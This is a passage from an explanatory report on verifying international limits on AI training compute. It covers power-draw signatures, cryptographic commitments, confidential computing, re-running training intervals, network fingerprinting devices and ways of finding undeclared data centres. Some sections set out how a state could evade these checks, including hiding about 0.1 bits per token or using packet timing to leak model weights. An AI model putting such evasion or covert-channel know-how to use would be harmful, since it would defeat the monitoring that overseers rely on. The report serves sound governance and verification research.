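However, all the power recordings were simulated. The model of training was based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to build the model of inference themselves and have not compared it with real recordings. If inference at real sites is more regular than they assumed, the false-alarm rate will be higher. Some permitted work, such as running a model on a large batch of stored questions, is regular. Equipment that steadies a site's power draw to help the grid could also weaken the signal, and the Verifier would then need a meter closer to the chips.

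The method would also detect permitted training. If an agreement allowed fine-tuning, or training below a threshold, the Verifier would have to work out which job was causing the rhythm and how large that job was. Power use is a poor guide to size, for the reasons the A100 measurements showed.

Experiments on a few chips show that training leaves physical traces on real hardware, and that the disguises tested so far often slow the work down. They are also an inexpensive way to find bad methods, since a method that fails on one chip with a cooperative operator is unlikely to succeed in a data centre whose operator is trying to evade it. But they can't settle how well these methods would work in practice, and they don't give error rates for a site where thousands of chips serve many users. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs in one machine and tested only Nvidia products, so their results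 may not apply to Google's or Huawei's chips. Kimpson tested a monitor on a model with 168 million parameters, far smaller than leading models.

Larger sites may be easier to monitor in some respects. A single chip does not exchange results with others, so the training rhythm changed the power use of one busy A100 by only about 0.4 per cent. Rahman and Tajdari also found disguised training easier to detect on several chips than on one. But a large site mixes more kinds of work, and its owner can rearrange them more freely. Measurements from real data centres, taken with an independent meter while the operator tries to avoid detection, are still missing. Kimpson and colleagues plan to record training on several chips with an external meter, but do not yet have the equipment.

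For these reasons, Koopmanschap and Barten would combine power readings with cameras, network measurements and re-running of declared work. Where doubt remained, the operator would switch the chips off and the Verifier would check continuously that they stayed off. This is much easier to check with a power meter, because a chip without power can't compute. But switching chips off also stops permitted work, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect governments to be more willing to join an agreement if reliable checks allow that work to continue.

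## Can a state prove what its chips did without exposing its secrets?

Power meters and chip readings can't show what data a model is learning from, so to check a rule about data, the Verifier needs access to the code, the training data and the model. Companies and armed forces are very reluctant to show these to a rival. Harack and colleagues describe an ideal they call verifiable confidential computing, in which nobody else can tell what the Prover computed, but the Prover can later prove its computation exactly and completely. No existing system does this, though they think existing technology could come close.

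### One training run from start to finish

Suppose a treaty forbids using more than 10^26 FLOP to train any one model, and also forbids training on the genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. A company in the Prover state wants to train a model with 10^11 parameters on 1.7 × 10^13 tokens. That takes about 10^25 FLOP, which 10,000 H100s could perform in 30 days at 40 per cent utilisation. Under the scheme that Harack and colleagues propose, the run would go roughly like this:

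1. Inspectors check which machines the company's data centre contains and how they connect to one another. They leave cameras and other sensors behind to show whether anyone changes the equipment.
2. The company writes a training plan that lists the data, the algorithm and the settings. It keeps the plan secret but sends the Verifier a cryptographic commitment to it.
3. During training, equipment in the data centre produces more commitments, covering the code, the data and the intermediate versions of the model. The Verifier stores these short codes, and the company stores the data behind them.
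4. The company later sends the data, in encrypted form, to a second data centre that both sides have inspected and that neither controls alone. Computers there recalculate the codes. If they match, the company has handed over the same data it committed to.
5. The computers run the agreed tests. They might search the training data for pathogen sequences and calculate the training compute from the plan.
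6. Both sides learn the result, and the second data centre erases the company's data.

The commitments usually come from a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short number, often 256 bits long. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different number. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the number to the file, or to find a second file that gives the same number. So the company can't swap the pathogen data for something harmless after it has sent the commitment.

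The treaty could also stop the company from using its new model before the tests are complete. Equipment at the first data centre would encrypt the finished model with two keys, one from each side, and the Verifier would release its key once the model had passed. This would give the company a strong reason to cooperate, but it would also let a rival state delay the use of a model that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

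The Verifier has secrets too, especially the exact test questions. The Prover will worry that a test program might copy out more than a result. Harack and colleagues propose letting both sides read the programs before they run, while hiding some of the test content. The Prover then needs assurance that the hidden content does what the Verifier claims. One suggestion is to compare the hidden content with public tests whose purpose everyone can check, but nobody has shown that this would work between rival states.

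Some cases may need human judgement. An assessor could examine the data inside the second data centre and report only a yes or no, perhaps by raising a flag that both sides can see from a distance. Because the assessor would remember the data afterwards, Harack and colleagues suggest banning assessors from working for governments or major AI companies for some years. They also consider making assessors live in isolation, but think this would be unworkable in most cases.

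The parties would also have to agree where to put the second data centre, because the host state could seize it. Harack and colleagues favour a neutral country, or several centres in different countries, and would let each side erase the computers' memory if it feared an attack. They think construction could begin at once, but they know of no public solution to the security problems. Disconnecting the centre from all networks would make it safer but harder for the two governments to monitor.

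Even if everything works, the scheme can only check rules that a computer can apply to digital records. It also can't fully verify work in which a model uses outside tools such as the internet, because data could enter or leave through those tools. This limit matters more now that AI systems carry out long tasks online.

### Did the chips do anything else?

Checking declared work doesn't rule out undeclared work, and Baker and colleagues treat ruling it out as a separate check. The company in the example could pass every test on its declared model and still have used some of its chips for another. A thousand H100s could perform about 10^24 FLOP in the same 30 days.

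The Verifier can again account for the chip time. The company had 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 300,000 chip-days, and says the declared run used all of them at 40 per cent utilisation. But if its engineers could have reached 50 per cent, the run would have needed only 240,000 chip-days, leaving 60,000, enough for a hidden run of about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The Verifier therefore needs to know how efficiently the declared work could have run, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem.

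A second approach is to make certain kinds of hidden work impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry a chatbot's answers, but not training updates, which are much larger. They think this needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the code. It would suit a site that had promised to do only inference, but not the company in the example, whose 10,000 chips have to train together.

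The Verifier could also ask for commitments to everything that passes between groups of chips, or in and out of the whole site. If those commitments were complete, an undeclared job would leave traces that the company couldn't explain.

### Two ways to produce trustworthy commitments

A commitment doesn't prove that the chips used the file behind it. The company could train on one dataset and commit to another, so the commitments have to come from equipment the company can't manipulate. Harack and colleagues describe two ways to arrange this.

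The first uses the confidential computing features already built into some AI chips, including Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations. Each of these chips contains a secret key. When a job starts, the hardware calculates a hash of the loaded code and signs it with the key. Anyone who checks the signature can confirm from a distance that the chip is running the approved code. This is called remote attestation. The chip also keeps data encrypted outside a protected area, so even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read or change it. The approved code can then produce commitments to all the job's inputs and outputs.

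All of this depends on the key staying secret, because someone who extracted it could forge the chip's reports. Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia did not intend the Hopper version to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, and under a treaty the machine would sit in a building the Prover controls.

The second way is to put devices on the network cables that would give the Prover a full copy of the traffic and send the Verifier only the commitments. The chips themselves would then not need any security features. Recording every exchange between chips would probably be impractical, because the chips in a pod (a unit of dozens to hundreds of chips that work together) exchange so much data. The devices would instead record what enters and leaves each pod, so they could miss what happens inside it.

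A state could use both methods at once. To cheat, it would then have to forge the chips' signatures and deceive the network devices while keeping the two records consistent. The second data centre would need something like confidential computing in either case, because both sides' secrets would be present there.

### On-chip or off-chip?

On-chip mechanisms are features inside the AI chip, such as confidential computing, while off-chip mechanisms are devices anywhere else, such as on network cables. The table compares the main options. Its times come from Harack and colleagues for network devices, from Scher and Thiergart for the separate secure processor, and from an estimate that Ansari cites for new chip features.

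| Mechanism | What both sides must trust | Main cost | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing confidential computing | The chip's maker, and the secrecy of each chip's key | Older chips lack it, so owners may have to replace them | Already on some leading chips |
| New features inside AI chips | The maker's secret designs and factories | Redesigning the chips and replacing old ones | 5.5 to 8 years until widespread |
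| A secure processor sealed in a case with the AI chip | The processor and its case | Fitting one to every chip, and perhaps slower work | Less than two years to design and test |
| Network devices | Simple hardware that both sides can inspect or build together | Installing them and closing every other route for data | Perhaps several months |

Baker and colleagues expect on-chip mechanisms to give the most precise evidence eventually, because they are closest to the calculation. But the mechanisms are hard to trust, because a leading chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and the only known way to examine them all is to destroy the chip, one layer at a time. Even then, the inspector can't be certain about the next chip from the same factory. Inspectors who destroyed 100 chips at random out of 10,000 would almost certainly find an altered one if a cheat had to alter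 10 per cent of them, but would have only a 1 per cent chance if a single altered chip were enough to leak secrets.

Chipmakers could let inspectors watch their chips being designed and made, but Harack and colleagues expect companies such as Nvidia and TSMC to resist, because their lead depends partly on trade secrets. Network devices and sensors can use older, simpler chips that both sides can examine or manufacture together. But simpler chips are slower, and it is unclear whether trustworthy ones could keep up with the traffic in a large data centre.

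Designers must also choose whether to spread a security feature across the chip or concentrate it in one place. In one design that Ansari describes, 10,000 small blocks on each chip would each keep a count of the computation still permitted and stop the chip when the count reached zero. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but no single case could protect them all. A single secure processor is easier to protect because it can be sealed in a case, but an attacker would have to defeat only that processor.

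Most chips already in use would need off-chip equipment, so an early agreement would probably have to rely on it. Confidential computing could provide a second source of evidence where the chips support it.

### Re-running a sample of the work

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) introduced the idea of checking a training run by repeating the steps between saved versions of the model. Harack and colleagues build on this idea, as do Scher and Thiergart.

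Suppose the company in the example saves 1,000 versions, about one every 43 minutes. After the company has committed to all the intervals, the Verifier picks 20 at random and the second data centre repeats them. That takes 2 per cent of the original computation, or six days on 1,000 H100s. The Verifier would have an 88 per cent chance of repeating at least one falsified interval if the company had falsified 10 per cent of them, but only an 18 per cent chance if it had falsified 1 per cent.

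Repeating a calculation doesn't always give exactly the same answer. Chips round numbers, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of addition. The Verifier therefore has to accept small differences, and a cheat can try to hide something within them. Harack and colleagues wrote in 2025 that perfectly repeatable training should be possible in theory but might not yet be on leading hardware.

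Progress since then has been clearest for inference. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) report in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that inference can already be repeated bit for bit if the hardware, the low-level software and the number of requests handled together all stay the same. They also cite DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that in April 2026 published software for running a leading model repeatably, apparently with little loss of speed. This makes re-running much more useful for checking the outputs a model gave its users, but it doesn't settle whether training across thousands of chips can be repeated exactly.

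Even if work could be repeated exactly, a company could cheat by designing its declared code and data to pass the re-run while concealing what the work was for. Baker and colleagues therefore want tests that can recognise such code and data. The Verifier also needs somewhere to do the re-runs, and Scher and Thiergart call a computing centre that rival states both trust "a tall order".

### Recording everything that enters and leaves

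In a June 2026 paper, Cankaya and colleagues developed the network method in more detail. They designed a device that would sit on every data cable between an AI data centre and the outside world and record a hash of everything that entered or left. The Verifier could later pick any hash and demand the data behind it, which the Prover would send to a trusted centre for checking.

The device first guards against hidden messages. Data travel through networks in small packets, and each packet carries some technical fields that the sender can fill in fairly freely. A data centre could hide messages in these fields or in the exact timing of its packets. The device therefore overwrites the fields with random values and sends the packets on a fixed schedule. To produce each random value, the Prover and the Verifier each commit to a number, then both reveal their numbers and the device combines them,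 so neither side can control the result.

The device then calculates the hashes and sends them to the Verifier along an optical fibre. A passive splitter diverts part of the light to the Prover's own monitor, so the Prover can check that nothing else travels along the fibre. Similar splitters let the Verifier watch the parts that the Prover controls. Neither side has to trust the other's processors, so neither has to examine a complicated chip for hidden changes.

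Hashes can reveal secrets if the data behind them are easy to guess. A chatbot may send its answer one token at a time, and a typical model has about 200,000 possible tokens. If the rest of each packet were predictable, the Verifier could calculate the hash for every possible token in advance, then read the answer by matching each packet's hash to a token. Cankaya and colleagues would prevent this by hashing many packets together, which makes the number of combinations far too large to search.

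Storage would be affordable. For a site with 100,000 AI chips running at full speed, a year of records would take up an estimated 1,260 petabytes for the Prover and 200 petabytes of hashes for the Verifier. The Prover's hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a site. These estimates are deliberately high, and better data management could reduce them by several orders of magnitude.

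Nobody has built the device. Cankaya and colleagues ran a small software simulation that handled about 39 megabits a second, but a single data-centre cable may carry 100 gigabits a second, more than 2,500 times as much. Other engineers have built the main components and used them at high speeds, for example to monitor stock exchanges. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

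The biggest remaining leak is through the model's answers. Because re-running has to tolerate small differences, a data centre could hide roughly 0.1 bits in each token. A site with 200,000 chips, all answering users at full speed, could leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to extract a one-terabyte model in less than three days. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example would need about nine days to leak their 200-gigabyte model. These are worst cases, since a site fully occupied with users has no chips free for hidden training, although it could train first and leak the result afterwards. Exactly repeatable inference would prevent most of this leakage.

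Other leaks are much smaller. The operator could fake hardware failures and encode information in when each answer breaks off, but Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would carry only about one kilobit a day. At that rate, a 200-gigabyte model would take millions of years to leak, though a short conclusion, such as which of two weapon designs works better, could leak within a day.

The device makes it hard to get the results of hidden work out of the data centre, but it doesn't stop the work itself or limit secret instructions coming in. It also works only if data has no other route, so inspectors would have to rule out hidden radio transmitters and signals sent through the power lines. It could be a strong barrier against a state that wants to train a forbidden model and then use it elsewhere, but it would do less against a state that keeps the model on site and needs only brief answers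 from it.

### What is missing, and how long would it take?

The largest gap is a shortage of trusted hardware. Recent chips support confidential computing, but existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states, according to *Summary*, a March 2026 overview of Scher and Thiergart's work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The network devices exist only as designs, and there is no second data centre that rival governments both trust. Harack and colleagues say that no civilian AI data centre is believed to be safe from a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities.

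Capability tests are another weak point if a treaty limits what a model can do, not just its FLOP or training data. Scher and Thiergart doubted such tests in 2024, and MIRI judged in 2026 that AI capabilities were still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

Physical tampering remains possible even with good equipment, because the Prover has the machines in its own building for years. The Verifier could send each device a coded challenge every few seconds and investigate if it failed to answer correctly. But AI chips also break down, and at the failure rate Meta reported when it trained Llama 3, a site with 10,000 chips would have about five unexpected failures a day. Each repair gives the Prover a chance to change something, so an inspector might have to be present. Sensors create risks too, because someone who measures a chip's power use a thousand times a second may be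 able to extract data from the chip.

Ansari argues that it would be enough for tampering to leave evidence that inspectors could find, even if the equipment isn't tamper-proof. The International Atomic Energy Agency applies this standard to nuclear material. It is easier to meet than making the equipment tamper-proof, but it protects the Prover's secrets less well, because detecting a theft doesn't undo the loss of the data.

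Estimates differ on how soon these checks could be ready. Harack and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a crash programme could provide politically workable checks at a few important data centres in about a year, and that stronger checks covering more hardware would take one to three years of intense effort. Ansari was more cautious in April 2026, finding that the mechanisms treaties need most, including cryptographic proof of training and computation meters inside chips, were also the least mature. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around both on-chip and off-chip checks until researchers make substantial progress.

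The estimates differ partly because Harack and colleagues' shortest one relies on existing chips and network technology at a few sites, while Ansari considers a wider range of hardware, much of which would require new chips. Their estimates also start from when governments make a serious effort. The most detailed network design of 2026 had not yet reached a hardware prototype, which suggests that this work is still at an early stage. One year therefore looks optimistic for anything beyond a pilot project.

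### What should happen to military computing?

Military computing is the hardest part of the scope to settle. Armed forces use AI with data they would never show a rival, and even revealing where their computers are could make the computers targets. Yet a secret military model may be what the other side fears most, and if the treaty leaves military computing out, a government can move forbidden work to a military site.

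Harack and colleagues suggest that an agreement could begin by exempting a limited number of sites or jobs from some checks, and tighten the limit over time. If a state with a million H100-equivalents could exempt 5 per cent of them, the gap would be the same as if it had 50,000 unseen chips, which could reach 10^26 FLOP in 58 days. The other side would at least know the size of the gap, which it wouldn't if the treaty exempted everything a government called military. However, rivals would also learn from the number and size of the exemptions how much of its computing the state devotes to its armed forces.

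Delayed disclosure would keep military computing within the treaty but protect its secrets for longer. The state would send commitments straight away and reveal the data behind them months or years later, when the data might be less sensitive. The parties could start with a long delay and shorten it as trust grew. However, a violation could go undiscovered until the delay ends. With a delay of one year, the same 50,000 chips could complete six training runs of 10^26 FLOP before the first check. Harack and colleagues would reduce this risk by having the state reveal some records early, chosen at random or by the Verifier.

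Their most ambitious idea is a way to verify shipping containers in which armed forces would run AI at secret locations. Both sides would first inspect the hardware at a special facility, then seal the container and switch on sensors that show whether anyone has opened it. The armed forces could then take it anywhere. The container would send its commitments to the Verifier through a network that the Prover runs to hide the location. If contact stopped for longer than agreed, the container would have to return for another inspection.

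Harack and colleagues call this highly speculative and describe several problems. The sensors might give away a container's location, because a hostile Verifier could set off an electromagnetic pulse or a small artificial earthquake and calculate the location from exactly when the sensors responded. Shielding, less precise sensors and strict control over who sees the readings would make this harder but might not prevent it. Nobody could replace a broken chip without bringing the container back, so owners would need to install spare chips or accept a slow loss of capacity.

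A container would also hold too few chips to train a leading model quickly. If each held 500 H100s, one container would need about 16 years to perform 10^26 FLOP, while a hundred containers working together would need 58 days. A treaty that limits training might therefore only need to restrict the connections between containers, leaving the work inside each one largely private. Harack and colleagues doubt whether armed forces would accept commitments to every byte, but they think even rough totals could help reassure a rival.

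## Can undeclared data centres be found?

Cameras, commitments and re-runs work only on equipment that the Verifier knows about. Suppose a state declares a million H100-equivalents and inspectors account for every hour of the chips' use. If the state has another 100,000 at a site it never reported, that site could perform 10^26 FLOP in 29 days at 40 per cent utilisation without causing any discrepancy in the declared sites' records.

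### Which part of enforcement fails first?

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips compliant, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding hidden capacity (existing chips that the Verifier doesn't know about). They then ask how well each task could still be done if a violation needed less and less computing.

The size of a violation matters little for monitored chips, because inspectors know where each chip is and the operator can cut the power as a last resort. The same is true of new chips as long as the Verifier can track them from the factory. Monitoring known chips and tracking new ones both become more expensive as more organisations gain the ability to break the rules, but neither fails at any particular violation size.

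Hidden capacity is harder to find at smaller sites, which have fewer outward signs and resemble more ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, of the three tasks, this one will fail first as the threshold falls. Yet two of the eight proposals they compared contain no measure for it, while all eight have measures for the other two.

If the tracking of new chips works, the Verifier only has to search for chips that existed when the agreement began.

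### Recognising a data centre from above

Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a large data centre needs a lot of cooling equipment, usually on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI data centres, and its *Methodology* says that its researchers look for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Together these distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or factory. In one case, the researchers had read that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched satellite images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings on it because they looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

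Cooling equipment also gives a rough idea of a site's size. At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. But such estimates can be badly wrong. The researchers once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because they had mistaken one kind of cooling for another.

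Smaller sites are much harder to recognise. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates, but extends the power figure for the largest site to include Scher and Thiergart's estimate of about 130 MW for 100,000 H100s.

| H100-equivalents | Power draw | Cooling equipment | What looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 to 130 MW | Long rows of chillers or cooling towers | Other very large data centres; in power records, smelters and large cryptocurrency mines |
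| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 data centres, plus factories, paper mills and big hospital campuses |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres, plus hotels, supermarkets and cold stores |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, plus millions of commercial buildings |

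Smaller data centres are harder to recognise by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs a building of only about 2,000 square metres, and a row of cooling towers stands out beside a building that small. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents instead uses long metal cooling units like those on many hospitals and offices. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container, cooled by the type of unit that 43 per cent of American commercial buildings have.

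### How reliable is the 10-megawatt limit?

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably find sites above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Their main evidence is a 2025 test by the researcher Joshua Clymer of a program for recognising data centres. The program found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

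Four sites is a small sample, and even a program that finds half of all small sites would miss four in a row about once in 16 tries. The test also included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program might have begun to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on this single analysis. The analysis shows that detection is possible at 10,000 H100-equivalents, but it doesn't establish the smallest detectable site, and intelligence agencies may well do better.

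A Verifier searching a whole country also needs a method that raises few false alarms. If a country had 500,000 candidate buildings and a program wrongly flagged one in 100, someone would have to investigate 5,000 false alarms. Scher and Thiergart add that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres. Some large data centres may also be hard to spot. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium AI chips. However, Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as each building uses more power.

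Satellites detect cooling equipment, so the smallest site they can find depends on how much power it uses. Each year, a site with the same power can do more computing, because chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips' performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. After three years at that rate, a new 10 MW site could hold about 41,000 H100-equivalents. This is another reason to track new chips, since operators of a hidden site who can't get them have to use the less efficient ones they already have.

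### Electricity records

A data centre's electricity use stays fairly level through the day, while most commercial buildings' use varies a lot. A Verifier with access to electricity companies' records could therefore look for large, steady customers. A 10 MW customer would be easy to find this way, but it would be hard to tell whether it was a data centre, because many factories also run day and night and the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites, some as large as 500 MW. The records would be almost no help in finding a 0.1 MW data centre. Wasil and colleagues likewise warn that coarse energy data may reveal only large violations.

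The Verifier needs the electricity company's cooperation to see these records, but it can take satellite images without the other state's consent. Aircraft can provide sharper images than satellites, but they need access to the country's airspace. Sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic signals have to be near the building, so they can help confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a whole country.

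Satellite images and electricity records provide different evidence, so using both helps. If satellite images missed 20 per cent of sites of a certain size, electricity records missed 50 per cent, and the misses were unrelated, only 10 per cent of the sites would be missed by both.

Hidden chips may also be inside a declared data centre, which Baker and colleagues treat as a separate case. A power meter is more useful here. Suppose a site declares 10,000 H100s, which should draw about 13 MW at full load, but the meter shows 15 MW. The extra 2 MW could power about 1,500 undeclared H100s. Scher and Thiergart note that this comparison becomes difficult when a site mixes old and new chips, or AI chips with other computers.

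### How much have outsiders found?

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located the sites of 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Its coverage has since grown. Epoch AI's database began with 13 of the largest American sites, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. *AI data centers* reports that by September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of global AI compute. The estimate for 3 December was 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The database now lists 96 sites, whose computing equipment can draw 15.1 gigawatts in total.

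The older figure isn't strictly comparable with the newer ones, because it is a share of chips rather than of the computing capacity in use. The interval is also wide. Still, researchers working mostly from public sources have probably located about half of the world's AI compute, which is encouraging for a Verifier with a government's resources.

The other half is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI gives priority to large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. It says that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute. Its researchers also depend on news reports, building permits and company statements, which are easier to find in the United States than in many other countries. They have still estimated that a Huawei site in Horinger, in China's Inner Mongolia region, has a capacity of nearly 80,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7 per cent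 of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre by computing power. But the Huawei site is commercial and was already known, which makes it a much easier test than a secret site would be.

### Sales records, chip tracking and money

The Verifier can look for missing chips instead of looking for buildings. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the owner and location of a random sample of chips, from manufacture until the owner destroys them. Sampling works well against large diversions. If a state had registered a million chips and secretly moved 10,000 of them, a random check of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. If it had moved only 100, the Verifier would have to check about 30,000 for the same chance.

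This works only if someone has recorded where each chip should be. Avellar and Grunewald explain that under current American rules, government records show how many chips a foreign customer has received over time, but not how many are at a site today. Most customers don't have to keep inventory logs for the government. After a distributor resells a chip, the original seller is generally not liable for what happens to it unless the seller knew that the distributor planned to divert it. Avellar and Grunewald rate checks on export documents as having low effectiveness, partly because people can forge the documents. They give a high rating to a newer idea of asking owners to send back particular chips at short notice, which an owner who had secretly passed those chips on would struggle to do.

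Such a sample would not include chips that nobody registered. Banks and customs officers might notice them. Wasil and colleagues suggest monitoring large purchases of AI hardware and comparing imports with the needs of declared sites. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. At that rate, a 10 MW site would cost about $380 million, but a 0.1 MW site would cost less than $4 million, which is much easier to overlook among ordinary business spending.

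Baker and colleagues also describe chips that would stop working without regular confirmation that their owner was complying. Hidden chips of this kind would soon be useless, so the Verifier wouldn't need to find them. But most existing chips lack this feature, and a state might be able to disable it.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

People who build or run a secret data centre can report it even if satellites can't detect it. Wasil and colleagues cite a case from 2016, when three whistleblowers exposed the misuse of customer funds at the American bank Merrill Lynch. The bank paid $415 million to settle, and the whistleblowers received $83 million. They could go to a regulator independent of their employer, but someone reporting a secret government project would take a far greater risk.

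Baker and colleagues propose that employees meet the Verifier's staff regularly and in person, because a government could block calls and messages. Employees could see some of their employer's declarations in confidence, so that they can recognise and report false ones. The Verifier could also interview employees and look for inconsistencies.

Nobody knows how reliably insiders would report an undeclared data centre, because that depends on how many people know about it and how loyal they are. Suppose each insider has a 1 per cent chance of reporting a site in a given year, independently of the others. With 200 insiders, the chance of at least one report is 87 per cent. With ten, it is less than 10 per cent. Insiders, like satellites, are therefore more likely to expose a large site than a small one.

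### What production totals rule out

A state can't hide more chips than it has obtained, so production records put an upper limit on hidden capacity. Roughly 4.5 million leading AI chips have no named owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of them, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for, and they treat that remainder as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

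A million H100-equivalents could perform 10^27 FLOP in about 29 days, so the limit alone isn't very reassuring. It is more useful when combined with satellite searches, because a single site of that size would be very hard to miss. Such a site would need about a gigawatt of power, roughly as much as the largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of. The million is also a worldwide figure, and no single state is likely to have all of it.

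The limit can't be more accurate than the total used to calculate it. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gave a total of just over 15 million, based on financial reports and analysts' estimates. That is about 5 million below Epoch AI's later figure for the end of 2025. The gap is several times larger than the million chips in question, though some of it may come from sales that the first count didn't yet include. A Verifier would need manufacturers' production records to set a tighter limit. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't show where it is, so the Verifier would still have to compare those records with what inspectors count at declared sites.

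### What if a state hides a site deliberately?

The detection limits above assume that nobody is trying to hide a data centre. When Koopmanschap and Barten assume deliberate concealment, they rate satellites, aircraft and electricity records as only partly effective at 100,000 H100-equivalents and ineffective at 10,000. They think a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. They say this is one of the least studied parts of their analysis and that the uncertainty is large.

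A treaty has to allow for such a state, so the Verifier needs the right to follow up on suspicions. Six of the eight proposals include challenge inspections, in which inspectors can demand to visit a suspected site. Baker and colleagues would start with requests for clarification and focused investigations, and use harsher measures, such as temporary shutdowns, only if doubts remained.

### The lowest threshold an agreement could enforce

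The table shows how long a hidden site of each size would need to reach different thresholds at 40 per cent utilisation.

| H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years |

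If the Verifier can find every site above 10,000 H100-equivalents, any single smaller site would need more than nine months to reach a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so the Verifier would have that long to discover the violation. If concealment means the Verifier can find only sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents, the threshold would have to be about 10^27 FLOP to allow the same time. With a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, 100 chips in a container would be enough for a violation, and no known method of searching from outside could reliably find them.

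These times are for single sites. If a state can train one model across many sites, the total number of hidden chips matters more than the size of the largest site. To be confident that a secret training run of 10^26 FLOP would take at least a year, the Verifier would have to rule out more than about 8,000 hidden H100-equivalents. The limit is about 800 for 10^25 FLOP and about 80,000 for 10^27. Public records are far less precise than this, since they leave roughly a million chips unexplained worldwide.

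An agreement reached today could therefore plausibly enforce a threshold of around 10^27 FLOP if manufacturers opened their production records. A threshold of 10^26 would also require unusually complete declarations and insiders willing to talk. Below that, the agreement would depend almost entirely on chip tracking and whistleblowers, because searches from outside would miss most sites large enough to break the rules.

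As training methods improve, the parties will probably have to lower the threshold towards data-centre sizes at which searches no longer work. Koopmanschap and Barten think progress on detection may be harder than on the other two tasks, so they don't conclude that research should concentrate on it. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could indefinitely prevent violations at a fixed amount of compute. They suggest using verification to oversee the most advanced AI while states prepare defences against abilities that will later spread to smaller sites.

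## Is data-centre computing harder to verify than weapons, materials or shared knowledge?

Governments have dealt with hidden factories and dual-use equipment in earlier agreements, which give some idea of what a Verifier could achieve with AI. In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged how well states could verify several kinds of AI agreement immediately and after five years of serious effort.

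| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | Verifiable after five years of effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Sharing knowledge, such as research on AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Sharing resources, such as AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Detecting AI emergencies and responding to them | No | Maybe |
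| Rules on data-centre computation | No | Yes |
| Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

### Why sharing is easier to verify than restraint

The members of a pooled project run it together, so each can see how the project uses its money and chips. States have pooled important resources before, as France, West Germany and four other countries did with coal and steel in the 1950s.

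If one state gives chips or research to another, both can easily confirm the delivery, although the sender might have tampered with the chips or falsified the findings. It is much harder to confirm that the recipient won't later use the chips or research against the sender. This is the political limit in the table, and Harack and colleagues expect better tools to ease it only slightly.

In both cases, a state mainly has to show that it did something, whereas most rules on computation require it to show that it did not do something. Some agreements require both kinds of proof. If states decided to develop the riskiest AI only in one joint project, they could verify the project itself fairly easily, but they would also have to check that nobody was doing the same work elsewhere.

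### Why data centres and weapons get different ratings

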